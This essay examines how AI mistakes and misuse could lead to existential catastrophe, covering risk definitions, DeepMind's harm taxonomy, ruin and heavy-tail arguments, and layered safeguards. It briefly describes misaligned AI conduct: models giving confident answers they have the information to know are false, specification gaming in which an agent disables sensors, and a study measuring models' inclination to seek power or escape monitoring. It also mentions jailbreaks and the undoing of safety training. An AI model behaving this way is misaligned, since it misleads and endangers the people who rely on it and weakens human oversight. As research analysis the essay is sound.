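# How a Mistaken or Misused AI System Could Cause an Existential Catastrophe

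## What counts as an existential risk, a mistake and a misuse

An artificial intelligence (AI) system could help cause human extinction, or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, without aiming to harm anyone. It could make an error in a setting where a single action can kill enormous numbers of people, for instance by reporting an incoming missile that does not exist. Or a person who wants mass death could use the system as a capable assistant. Researchers call the first a mistake and the second misuse, and they usually discuss both separately from the better-known worry that machines could turn against their makers.

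*How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) lays out that older worry premise by premise. Somebody builds a system with a decisive advantage over human intelligence, and people may then be unable to control it. Its goals need not match human values, and nearly any goal would lead it towards sub-goals that conflict with human interests. The argument from mistake and misuse depends instead on an AI system being used in a dangerous setting, such as a weapon, a laboratory that handles pathogens, or the office of an official with the authority to start a war. The system can be obedient, easy to switch off and less clever than the people using it.

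### Existential risk and global catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gave the standard definition of an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. Bostrom's later paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) still includes both extinction and the lasting loss of a good future, and it rates risks by scope and severity. Vold and Harris explain scope as the number of people at risk and severity as how badly the event would affect them. An existential risk ranks at the top of both scales because it would affect all or almost all future generations and either kill people or ruin their lives for good. The clearest example is an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs.

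A global catastrophe does serious harm worldwide but leaves humanity able to recover. The 1918 influenza pandemic, for example, killed between 3 and 6 per cent of the world's population by a common estimate, but the population kept growing afterwards.

The most important word in the definition is "permanently". A worldwide tyranny with no way out would count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died of it. A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would not count, and neither would a world war fought with conventional weapons. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom classified both as "endurable" risks but stressed that endurable does not mean acceptable.

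Permanence is hard to judge, and the philosopher Hilary Greaves doubts that the concept of existential catastrophe is settled. Her paper *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) surveys the rival definitions. Some are based on how things turn out, and others on the prospects people have at the time. Definitions based on prospects differ over whether the relevant loss is of expected value or of potential. Suppose a war destroys industrial civilisation and leaves the survivors one chance in ten of rebuilding it, and they rebuild. The war was not an existential catastrophe under a definition based on outcomes. It was one under a definition based on expected value, because on the day after the war humanity had lost most of what it could reasonably hope for. The answer is less clear under a definition based on potential, because a good future remained possible throughout.

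Vold and Harris distinguish direct existential risks, which affect every person, from indirect ones, in which a disaster leaves behind conditions that humanity does not survive. They think direct existential risks from AI are even more improbable than indirect ones. The distinction matters for AI mistakes and misuse because few of the events they might cause would kill everyone at once. Anyone who calls an AI-triggered war or epidemic existential therefore needs to explain the aftermath as well as the event.

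### What AI systems can do in late 2026

The systems at issue are mostly language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write prose and produce software. An agent is a language model that a developer has connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and allowed to work through a task over many steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks agents by their "time horizon", the length of task they complete in half of attempts. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon, on tasks that mostly involve software, doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. By definition,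 a model fails half of the tasks at the edge of its horizon. A very capable system can therefore still make frequent errors, and outside a test, users may have no answer key to check its work against.

### Misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks

The most detailed attempt to sort AI harms by cause comes from Google DeepMind. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, divide them into four areas. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which in their paper means roughly a system as good as the top one per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks.)

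- Misuse: a user deliberately has the system cause harm, against the developer's intent. A hacker who uses a model to attack critical infrastructure is the standard example.
- Misalignment: the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. It might give confident answers that survive human checking even though it has the information that they are false.
- Mistakes: a short series of outputs causes harm and the system did not know that it would. An agent running a power grid, unaware that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads the line and blacks out a region.
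- Structural risks: harm grows out of the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, so that correcting any one of them would not have prevented it. A slow drift of political and economic decisions into the hands of machines would belong here.

The areas are separated because each calls for different remedies. Shah and colleagues say that the areas overlap and do not cover everything. Vold and Harris follow an earlier scheme that divides risks into accidents, misuse and structure. DeepMind's version in effect splits accidents in two, according to whether the system knew it would cause harm.

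The paper uses "knew" in a technical and very broad sense. A system's behaviour counts as misaligned if it causes harm for an "intrinsic" reason that the designers would not endorse, and a reason is intrinsic if the system could in principle predict it. The system need not be able to put the reason into words; it is enough that researchers could train a probe (a small program that reads a model's internal activity) to detect it. An "extrinsic" reason lies in surroundings that the system had no information about. Shah and colleagues give the example of a joke about death told to a user who is at a funeral. The joke is a mistake because nobody had told the system where the user was.

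These definitions suit an AI developer deciding which defences to build, but they suit a discussion of catastrophe slightly less well. A government that built its own model to design biological weapons would not be misusing it in DeepMind's sense, since user and developer would want the same thing. The wide sense of "know" also means that a loan-screening program with a learned statistical bias counts as misaligned, although such a program hardly has goals.

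Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system's help, whoever built the system. A mistake is harm that results from an AI system's wrong output or action and that neither the system nor its user aimed for. Misalignment covers only systems that pursue aims their developers and users did not intend.

### Why DeepMind gives mistakes less attention

Shah and colleagues put mistakes out of scope because, they argue, severe harm from a mistake is much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. When a system makes a mistake, no adversary is searching for gaps in the defences. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, has already made severe harm from human error extremely rare, and it should work about as well on machine error, though they concede that the rarity partly reflects their high bar for "severe". Where adversaries do exist, defences strong enough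 to stop them should also stop mistakes. And because mistakes come from a lack of ability or information, the industry's constant effort to build more capable systems also reduces them.

They suggest reducing the remaining risk by keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, using a "shield" to check its actions before they take effect, and introducing systems in stages, as makers of self-driving cars do.

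Shah and colleagues also name two settings where the reassurance is weaker. In research, an AI system might develop a harmful technology without recognising it as harmful. Their example is mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that existing life uses. Scientists published a warning about it in 2024, and they suggest that without this warning, an AI system might have developed it without recognising the danger. In military settings, competition could push a state to deploy AI despite the risk.

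The general argument looks sound for power grids and factories, but only as long as people keep applying the precautions, and in the military exception they have a reason to stop. The point about adversaries also has a gap, because defences against attackers are designed to catch hostile outsiders, while a wrong answer from a trusted tool arrives through a trusted colleague. So the DeepMind paper supports the view that most AI mistakes will stay small. It gives much less reason to expect this in weapons research and war, which are the main focus of the argument for existential risk from mistakes.

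### Three hard cases

Some cases are hard to classify. An intelligence analyst might ask a chatbot what a ship is carrying, get a false answer and pass it up the chain. Something similar happened before US forces called off the boarding of a Chinese vessel in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The analyst wanted the truth, so this isn't misuse. It seems to be a mistake, but DeepMind's short definition refers to outputs that "directly" cause harm, and here several people stand between the output and any shooting. It makes more sense to count two errors, the false answer and people's trust in it, than to call the whole thing human error. A rule that excused the machine whenever a person acted on its answer would excuse nearly everything a chatbot can get wrong.

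The classification also depends on what happened inside the model. If the model had no information about the cargo, the error was extrinsic and therefore a mistake. If its internal activity marked the answer as a guess, but training had rewarded a confident tone anyway, the error would count as misalignment under DeepMind's test. The analyst cannot tell which of these happened, and the ship would be boarded in either case.

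In the next case, a scientist with good intentions asks an AI system for help designing a new microbe, and every answer is technically correct. Nobody intends harm, so any harm is a mistake, provided that "wrong output" includes help that was wrong to give as well as false claims. Shah and colleagues classify a similar case as a mistake, in which an AI system designs a compound whose destructive properties it did not foresee, like the fictional ice-nine in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*. Mirror life would now be harder to classify, because a model trained on the 2024 warning about it has the relevant knowledge, and if it helps anyway, the reason may be intrinsic to the model. If a stranger later uses the scientist's published method to kill people, the stranger has misused the research, but has misused the AI only if they also got help from it.

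The last case is an agent that follows a badly worded order literally. An operator at a chemical plant types "stop the alarms", meaning that someone should fix the cause, and the agent disables the sensors. The operator did not want a leak. If the agent had only those three words, it lacked context, like the agent on the power grid, and the result is a mistake. But a capable model can usually predict that nobody wants a chemical plant without sensors. If it could predict this and went ahead because its training had rewarded completing instructions, then under DeepMind's scheme this would suggest misalignment through "specification gaming", in which flawed rewards or training data give a system incentives that conflict with its designers' wishes.

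This last case also weakens one of the reasons for setting mistakes aside. As models learn more, fewer of their harmful acts can count as mistakes under DeepMind's definition, because the model had the information somewhere. Part of the expected fall in mistakes could therefore be relabeling, with no reduction in harm. Under the plainer definitions, all three cases remain mistakes as long as the system didn't cause the harm to serve an aim of its own.

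### Obedient systems and misuse

Making an AI system reliably do what people want may increase the danger of misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that an aligned AGI would still create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk. They think the increase is avoidable, since some approaches to alignment would in principle leave the risk of misuse unchanged.

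Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, tested for this trade-off. They trained copies of a small language model, Mistral-7B, on three sets of written principles. One set described a generally helpful and harmless assistant, another a virtuous agent with its own sense of dignity, and the third a subordinate agent that takes its goals from human authority. They then measured how far each model favoured behaviour such as seeking power or escaping human monitoring, and how readily it helped with weapons, cybercrime, harassment and similar requests. The subordinate models favoured power-seeking and similar behaviour the least, but they helped most readily with harmful requests. The main results held on two larger models.

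Del Pinal and colleagues deliberately made the set-up extreme by basing the subordinate principles on Aristotle's account of the "natural slave". They also measured compliance with test prompts, which falls far short of a completed attack. All the trained models tended to become safer on ordinary harmful requests, so the subordinate ones were worse only compared with the other trained models. The experiment supports the direction of the trade-off, but its size in commercial products is unknown.

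### Two routes to a catastrophic action

A catastrophic action is a single act, or a short chain of acts, whose harm is vast and irreversible. Examples include launching nuclear weapons at a city and releasing an engineered virus that spreads between people. The argument that the harm from some AI errors has no safe upper limit depends on such actions being possible, because the damage from most errors is naturally limited.

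An AI system could contribute to a catastrophic action by controlling a weapon, recommending its use, or helping somebody build it. It could also lead a president, a general or a laboratory head to perform the act, by arguing them into it or giving them a false picture of the world. Either can start from a mistake or from misuse. Shah and colleagues list persuasion among the ways to misuse AI, partly because a machine can hold tailored conversations with many people at once and never tires.

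The routes can also combine. A state detects an attack and orders nuclear use through a system of people, sensors, computers and communications. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that using AI throughout this system, and in the conventional systems that feed it, may give leaders false confidence in the information behind their decisions. Under a rule that only a human may order a launch, a person could still order one because of an AI system's error.

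## The argument that some AI errors have no safe upper limit

Four premises lead to the conclusion that AI mistakes and misuse might cause more damage than people could repair. If people could always repair the damage, mistakes and misuse would be an ordinary problem for engineers and police.

1. AI systems will sometimes err, and people will sometimes misuse them.
2. Some of these failures can lead to a catastrophic action, either through weapons or through the people whom an AI system informs or persuades.
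3. The harm from some catastrophic actions has no limit short of an existential catastrophe.
4. Nobody can correct such harm afterwards, so people cannot learn to avoid it by trial and error.

If all four premises hold, AI mistakes and misuse could cause an existential catastrophe. The premises don't include probabilities, so two people could accept all four and still disagree by a factor of a thousand about how likely that outcome is.

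Few people dispute the first premise. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) cites that year's International AI Safety Report, which concluded that "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs". The second premise depends on evidence about nuclear decisions, biological weapons and leaders' beliefs. The third and fourth premises concern the structure of the harm.

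None of the premises requires a machine with goals, because a person can supply the goals and the plan. People did this with Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. They could use an AI system with much broader skills in the same way, and this could happen sooner than a machine takeover because it requires less of the machine. Needing a human planner also limits the danger somewhat, because one person can direct only so many systems at once, and a group that coordinates people, money and machines leaves traces that investigators can find.

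### What "no upper limit" can mean

Writers on AI risk sometimes describe the possible damage as unbounded. The grantmaker Holden Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that AI could speed up the development of some enormously powerful technology, and that the potential damage in the wrong hands was "nearly limitless". *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* (2024), published by AI Impacts, a research project on the long-run effects of AI, quotes this passage ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2025), by the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, distinguishes "high danger", in which the possible harm becomes extremely large, from "arbitrary danger", in which it has no inherent limit.

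An AI error cannot literally be arbitrarily dangerous, because humanity has a finite number of members and, as far as anyone knows, a finite future. Losing all of that would be the maximum harm. Cappelen and colleagues suggest in a footnote that there may be no maximum, since an AI system could torture people for ever instead of killing them. That would raise the maximum, but the harm would still be finite unless "for ever" is meant literally, and it is hard to see how a mistake alone would lead to such torture.

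The third premise holds in a weaker form. For some actions, nothing about the action itself stops the harm before it reaches the ceiling. A crashing airliner can kill only the people on board and some on the ground, but a virus that spreads between people is not limited to a fixed group of victims.

The harm an error causes can be far out of proportion to its size. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of the spacecraft Mariner 1, which was lost because of a single missing hyphen. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes the American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954. Scientists calculated that the bomb would yield 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, because they assumed that only one of its two lithium isotopes would react. The other reacted too, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons, about a thousand times the Hiroshima explosion. Fallout poisoned islanders downwind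 and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

About a decade earlier, Manhattan Project scientists had calculated whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and correctly concluded that it would not. Bostrom considers it lucky that the error was in the lithium calculation instead. If the atmosphere had been flammable, and if this had been as easy to overlook as the lithium reaction, life on Earth would have ended in 1945. Scientists could have made the same kind of mistake in either calculation, and only the physics determined how much harm it would do. The example shows that careful people can get a number badly wrong without knowing in advance how serious the consequences will be, though it doesn't show that present-day research contains a similar danger.

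One shortcut to the third premise is to argue that damage grows with capability. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, found only three speakers who reasoned this way, against nine who argued that progress is outrunning safety and foresight. The shortcut also overlooks what a system is used for. Capability matters mainly because people give more capable systems more important jobs. A crude model wired into an early-warning system might do far more damage than a brilliant one that only tutors children in algebra.

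### Why a good average is not reassuring

Suppose system A makes an error once in every 100 uses, and each error causes 1 unit of harm. Its expected harm is 1/100 × 1 = 0.01 units per use. System B makes an error only once in every 10,000 uses, but one in 1,000 of its errors causes a billion units of harm. Its expected harm is 1/10,000 × 1/1,000 × 1,000,000,000 = 100 units per use, 10,000 times that of system A.

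B would look a hundred times better than A on a test of accuracy. Its severe error occurs once in ten million uses, so a tester who ran B a million times would have about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it. Improving B's accuracy by removing all its minor errors would barely reduce the expected harm.

Harm like B's is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few rare events account for most of the expected total. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) explains the idea by comparing weight with wealth. No person weighs more than ten average adults, so adding one person to a crowd barely changes its total weight. But one person can be richer than the poorest two billion combined, so a sample that misses the billionaires badly underestimates total wealth.

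They argue that heavy tails come from interdependence. Separate errors tend to average out, but when one failure sets off the next, a single event can outweigh all the others. Their example is the financial crash of 2008. Data since the 1980s had looked so stable that economists called the period "the great moderation", while financial firms were becoming more dependent on each other. People who relied on that calm record underestimated the risk. They could make the same mistake with an AI system's record from its first few years of use, especially if the system keeps being connected to more things.

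Repetition is a second problem, because a failure rate that seems negligible for one decision can make failure almost certain over the life of a widely used product. If a failure has probability p at each decision, and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n decisions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in a million, that chance is about 63 per cent after a million decisions and about 95 per cent after three million.

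### The ruin argument

Most products are acceptable even if they are certain to fail occasionally, because people can repair the damage and carry on. Taleb and colleagues are concerned with losses that cannot be recovered, which mathematicians of gambling and insurance call "ruin". A gambler who has lost everything cannot win it back because he can no longer play. If someone accepts a one-in-ten-thousand chance of ruin because it is small and arises only once, the same reasoning will justify the next such chance, and the one after that. As these risks accumulate, the probability of ruin approaches 1.

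The risk of ruin also can't be learned from experience in the usual way. Engineers count past accidents and regulators wait for evidence of harm, which works well when the first accidents are survivable. Evidence of ruin arrives too late to help, and the absence of ruin so far proves little, since nobody would be around to observe it if it had happened. This is the best support for the fourth premise. Taleb and colleagues conclude that anyone who proposes an action with a suspected risk of worldwide ruin should have to show with near-certainty that it is safe.

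The argument's conclusion is stronger than its mathematics supports. Its premise is that ruin is infinitely harmful because it lasts for all future time, and that cost-benefit analysis therefore breaks down. But an infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so a one-in-a-billion chance of ruin would count as just as bad as a 50% chance. This gives no way to choose between two policies that both carry some risk of ruin, and banning a technology can carry risk too, for example if it would have stopped a pandemic. It makes more sense to treat the loss as enormous but finite. This leaves open the separate dispute over how much weight to give tiny probabilities of enormous losses.

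Under the theorem about repeated exposure, the total probability of ruin approaches 1 unless the risk shrinks fast enough. For example, if the risk starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every year, the total over all time stays below 2 per cent. So the argument is stronger against taking the same risk indefinitely than against going through a dangerous period that ends.

Somebody must also decide which risks count as ruin. Taleb and colleagues include genetically modified crops but exclude nuclear energy, because they think its harm is comparatively limited and better understood. A reader who classified those two the other way would get the opposite policies from the same theorems. Classifying AI is even harder, because the term covers both spam filters and systems that advise generals.

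### Low stakes and catastrophes

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems from human feedback, explains more exactly when an average is good enough. *Low stakes alignment* defines a low-stakes situation as one in which we care very little about any small number of decisions. We care only about how the system behaves over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. If the world changes, the system performs badly until its developers retrain it, but its errors in the meantime do little harm.

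The formal version requires that the system's total shortfall relative to a perfectly aligned one be at most proportional to ρk√T, where T is the number of decisions, ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause, and k is the delay, counted in decisions, before training catches up. Four times as many decisions only double the permitted shortfall, so the permitted average per decision falls by half. Learning theorists can prove guarantees of this kind for simple learning problems, and Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks.

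The bound is useful only if ρk is small compared with everything at stake. If one decision can start a nuclear war, ρ is about as large as everything at stake, and a system could satisfy the bound and still destroy the world. A large k can also make the bound useless. A million copies of a model, each making one decision a minute, make 1.44 billion decisions in a day, so k can be large even if someone notices a fault after only a day.

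Low stakes do not guarantee safety either. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in thousands of tiny steps. If people cannot understand what the AI systems are doing, things could still get steadily worse. But this kind of failure would differ from a catastrophic action, and it would give people more time to notice.

Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) defines a catastrophe as something too bad to be allowed "even a single time". Its example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. In the paper's model, an agent earns rewards over many episodes but fails immediately if any episode is catastrophic. During training, a judge can inspect any imagined episode and say whether it would be a catastrophe, but during real use there is no time to consult the judge. The agent is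 therefore scored separately on its chance of catastrophic failure and on its total reward if no catastrophe happens, and a high reward cannot make up for a high chance of catastrophe.

With unlimited computing power, developers could search every possible situation for catastrophes and train the agent to avoid each one. In practice, they would have to train an adversary to generate situations in which the agent fails. When the adversary can no longer find any, the agent moves on to the real episode. This works only if the adversary can find the kinds of situations that would make the agent fail in reality, and Christiano doubted that the method would be enough by itself.

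In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind paper that sorts AI harms, objected to another of Christiano's assumptions, that some way of behaving avoids catastrophe in every environment. This is false if the judge looks only at outcomes, because some environments produce disaster whatever the agent does. The judge would have to consider whether the agent's actions were knowably going to cause something bad.

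That repair makes the problem solvable but leaves out many mistakes. An AI system with a false map or a broken sensor might act sensibly on the evidence it has, and people would still die. Training against catastrophic decisions would not prevent such mistakes, because the decision was reasonable. Safeguards outside the system would have to keep it from taking actions that nobody can undo.

### More people with access to more dangerous tools

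The risk of misuse depends partly on how many people have access to a dangerous technology. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Most people would never have built one, but in any large population a few would, out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, or for extortion. Bostrom calls those who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves "the apocalyptic residual".

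The expected number of attackers is the number of people with access multiplied by the share who would attack. Suppose the share is one in a million. If 1,000 specialists have access, the expected number of attackers is 0.001. If 100 million people have access, it is 100, even though each person is no more likely to attack.

The more damage one attack can do, the fewer people can safely have access to the technology behind it. Bostrom compares two cases in which five semi-skilled people can build a weapon in a year. In the first, the weapon is a single bulky bomb of a few kilotons, and most cities would probably survive. In the second, it is a biological agent that can kill billions from one release, and civilisation would probably not last more than a few years. AI could move a technology towards the second case by making weapons easier to build, deadlier, or both.

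The "vulnerable world hypothesis" is the claim that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless policing and global governance become far stronger. Bostrom leaves open whether it is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. That threshold is well short of an existential catastrophe, so even a proof of the hypothesis would not establish the third premise.

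The multiplication also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that people with access are as likely to attack as anyone else. Becoming a virologist takes years of training, and people who want to kill everyone may seldom complete it or find colleagues to help. An AI system that replaced both the training and the colleagues would remove these obstacles. AI Impacts makes a related point about "unpopular projects". The need for many workers has always hindered large projects that most people would refuse to join or would try to stop, such as genocide, but a few people may be enough if AI can do the work.

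This argument is one of four versions of the argument from "catastrophic tools" on the AI Impacts page. The others are that AI will speed up the discovery of dangerous technologies, that it may bring about a vulnerable world, and that more powerful technology means more chances of a catastrophic accident. The last version is about mistakes, so it doesn't assume that anyone intends harm.

AI Impacts also gives the counterarguments that general intellectual labour should speed up vaccines, detectors and other protections, and that many technologies speed up progress, so it isn't clear that AI is worse than the others. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024) adds that a dangerous technology may exist without anyone using it, and that technologies deadly enough to threaten extinction may not be feasible soon. Nuclear history gives some support to the point about use,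 since nine states have nuclear weapons and none has used one in war since 1945. But nine governments with a great deal to lose are very different from millions of anonymous users.

The counterargument I find hardest to dismiss is that these arguments show that wider access raises the risk, but not by how much. A rise from one in a billion to two in a billion would be consistent with them.

### Aircraft, nuclear plants and layered safety

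People accept air travel even though it has rare and terrible failures. Aviation and nuclear power rely on several layers of protection, so that an accident happens only when all of them fail together. These layers are often compared to a stack of Swiss cheese slices whose holes seldom line up. Dung and Mai compare one safeguard that fails 1 per cent of the time, which leaves a 1 per cent risk, with ten safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time. The ten leave a risk of one in ten billion if their failures are independent. If they always fail together, the risk is 10 per cent, because nine of them add no protection.

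Real safeguards fall somewhere between these two cases. Suppose that two checks each miss 1 dangerous case in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both checks miss 1 case in a million. But if the second check repeats a tenth of the first one's misses, both miss 1 case in 10,000, a hundred times as many. A less accurate second check can then be the better choice. If it missed 1 case in 100, but independently of the first, both would miss only 1 case in 100,000. Dung and Mai draw the same lesson for research, where a method that fails under different conditions from the rest can be worth more than one that fails less often.

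AI systems seem likely to make correlated errors, because developers run identical copies of one model and often use one model to check another. Dung and Mai describe a training method in which an AI evaluator grades an AI generator, and it can work even when both started as the same model. This saves money, but the evaluator will probably share any blind spot that comes from their common starting point. The "shield" that Shah and colleagues suggest for checking an AI system's actions could have the same problem.

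Dung and Mai checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions under which they might fail, such as a sudden jump in capability or developers who are unwilling to pay for safety. They tentatively found that many techniques share failure conditions, though the overlap varies notably. The analysis is theoretical and leaves out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance, which are probably the safety layers most different from the rest. It gives reason to distrust claims that the techniques fail independently, but it doesn't measure how correlated their failures are.

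The figure of 63 per cent assumed that decisions were independent. If a million identical copies all face the same question and give the same answer, the chance of any failure falls back to one in a million, but all million copies then fail together if one does. This correlation makes a disaster less likely if a single failure can cause it, as when a false missile alarm starts a war. But when harms add up, correlation replaces a steady series of small accidents with one huge accident, which is how a heavy tail arises.

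Aircraft of the same model share software too, so a single flaw can spread through a whole fleet. The same flight-control software contributed to two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. After the second crash, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days, and Boeing changed the software. Trial and error worked here, though only after a terrible loss of life, because regulators survived the first two failures and could act on them.

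Speed matters because the later layers of protection are often people. A pilot may have minutes to notice a fault, and an inspector has weeks. If an AI agent completes an action in seconds, people can check it in time only if the system is designed to wait for them. Adding that wait is fairly simple, but rivals in a war or a market have reasons to drop it.

Breadth of use may be the most important difference. Engineers know what an aircraft is for and can test it in nearly all the conditions it will meet. A language model may write a poem, a contract and a laboratory protocol within the same hour, and its developers cannot test every use. *The AI Risk Spectrum* contrasts the extensive testing in aviation, pharmaceuticals and nuclear engineering with AI development, which often follows the habits of consumer software, where a failure is an inconvenience. This description fits many AI products,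 but it is little evidence of what standards a nuclear command would apply.

The success of layered safety in other fields supports some optimism about AI, provided that the layers differ from each other and a failure in one place doesn't spread. People can arrange both conditions. For example, a state could keep AI out of its launch procedures, require physical evidence from a second kind of sensor, or hold laboratory orders until a human who hasn't seen the model's recommendation has reviewed them.

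### From large impacts to large risks

Some people argue more briefly for a similar conclusion, reasoning that AI will change the world enormously and that enormous changes bring enormous risks. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021) sets this out in five steps. Advanced AI will probably have a large impact compared with other developments, so it is more likely than they are to affect humanity's long-term course. Developments with larger effects are more worth influencing, other things being equal, and AI looks possible to influence. Therefore AI is especially worth trying to influence.

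This conclusion is about where to spend effort, and someone could accept it and still think AI will be wonderful. The researcher Richard Ngo distinguishes a weak version, in which AI is at least as big an economic jump as the industrial revolution, from a strong version, in which humans become the second most intelligent species. The strong version is an argument about losing control to machines. The researcher Ben Garfinkel has noted that the weak version needs an extra premise, that people have some feasible way to change the long-term outcome. It isn't obvious that anyone in 1780 had a feasible way to change the long-term outcome of the industrial revolution.

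AI Impacts also objects that it is unclear what counts as one "development", since anyone who lumps enough things together gets a large impact. Electricity production has a vast effect on the world compared with its sudden absence, yet people don't regard power companies as an existential risk. The objection seems right to me. The argument from mistakes and misuse depends on the worst thing that a single use of a technology could do, and we can infer little about that from the technology's total effect.

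Another argument in *Ten arguments* comes closer to supporting the four premises. Developers repeatedly modify AI systems until they behave as desired, rather than building them part by part, and don't understand the mechanisms that result. Such systems are more likely to have undesired effects, which may be catastrophic if the systems are powerful. AI Impacts answers that people have long used biological products without understanding them deeply, and that a higher chance of harm doesn't make the harm large enough to threaten humanity. The argument therefore supports the first premise better than the third.

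### Making AI serve its users can help the wrong ones

The obvious way to reduce mistakes is to make AI systems more reliably do what their users want, but some argue that this raises the risk of misuse. In the simplest form of the argument, the philosopher Simon Friederich points out that a completely aligned system would try to do whatever its operators want, so a small group that controlled a very powerful one could use it to dominate everyone else.

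Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that this does not follow from the meaning of the word, because it depends on whose goals the system serves. A system that serves only its operators leaves everyone else unprotected, while one that serves every being whose interests count morally protects them all. A system can therefore be both aligned and hard to misuse without contradiction, but its makers would have to give up some control over it, which the people who pay for AI systems may not want.

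Alignment also comes in degrees. A system whose goals match its user's today, but do not change when the user's do, is poorly suited to helping with a harmful plan that has many steps. A system that follows its user's changing goals is more useful to everybody, including criminals. The worst system would be reliable enough for one catastrophic misuse but too unreliable to stay under control afterwards.

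How people can misuse a model depends largely on their access to it. Anyone with a chat window can try a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's restrictions. Retraining the model requires deeper access, and editing its internal activity requires deeper access still. If a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can do all of these things and cheaply undo its safety training. The paper that introduced constitutional AI, a method in which a model's training feedback comes from another model guided by written principles, concedes that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

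Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, which reduces the danger. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a system that wasn't trained well to be helpful would be much less dangerous, even if it never learned to refuse anything.

The trade-off probably depends on where the model is used. In a missile-warning centre, where only a few vetted people have access, unreliability is likely to be the greater danger. In a public chatbot with a billion users, helpfulness itself is more of a concern. Making all models more obedient, or all of them less so, would suit only one of these settings.

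### Does safety work only postpone the fall?

Cappelen and colleagues argue that safety work may be harmful even if nobody misuses it. They imagine a rock climber, four feet up and certain to fall, who asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be wrong to give it to her, because the chalk would only let her climb higher before she falls, and she might then die instead of breaking a few bones.

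The argument about AI has four premises. The first is that an AI safety failure, defined as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, is certain. The second is that the more powerful AI is at the first failure, the worse we should expect things to be. The third is that safety measures raise AI's expected power at the first failure. The fourth is that we should not do what we expect to make things worse. Together, these premises imply that we should not provide AI safety. The argument is presented as a puzzle about which premise to reject. It is not extended to ordinary precautions such as aircraft maintenance checklists, which do not obviously make the next aircraft more dangerous.

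The argument depends mostly on the assumption that failure is certain. Suppose AI would fail early and do 1 unit of harm without safety work, but would fail later and do 10 units with it. If the later failure is certain, safety work makes the harm ten times worse. If safety work also cuts the probability of that failure to 5 per cent, the expected harm is 0.5 units and the work is worth doing. The break-even probability is 10 per cent. In an online discussion of Cappelen and colleagues' paper, one reader asked whether the paper was assuming its conclusion, and the complaint has some force on this point.

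Proponents of this argument give three reasons for it. Every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, which limits its reliability. Near-perfect safety requires ever finer control, as when a dart player aims at smaller and smaller targets, while random force is enough to do damage. And even if safety and danger grow at the same pace, danger will sometimes be briefly ahead. These are good reasons to expect some failures, but weaker reasons to expect failure at every level of power, because people can also limit what they connect a system to.

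Cappelen and colleagues also supply the best counterexample. In it, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. If you do, the first attack will kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000. You should obviously save the village anyway, because the town and the city will be attacked whatever you do. Counting only the first failure therefore gives the wrong answer whenever later failures will happen regardless. They reply that nobody can be sure later AI failures will happen regardless, and that a small early disaster might prompt precautions that prevent a larger one. That is possible, but it is uncomfortable to rely on because 10,000 people would have to die first.

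Cappelen and colleagues accept in a footnote that, if there is a maximum level of damage, their argument applies only below a height that might be fatal. A climber who is already high enough to die gains nothing from falling sooner. So anyone who believes that AI could already contribute to an existential catastrophe has little reason to withhold safety measures that, like the climber's chalk, help prevent a fall.

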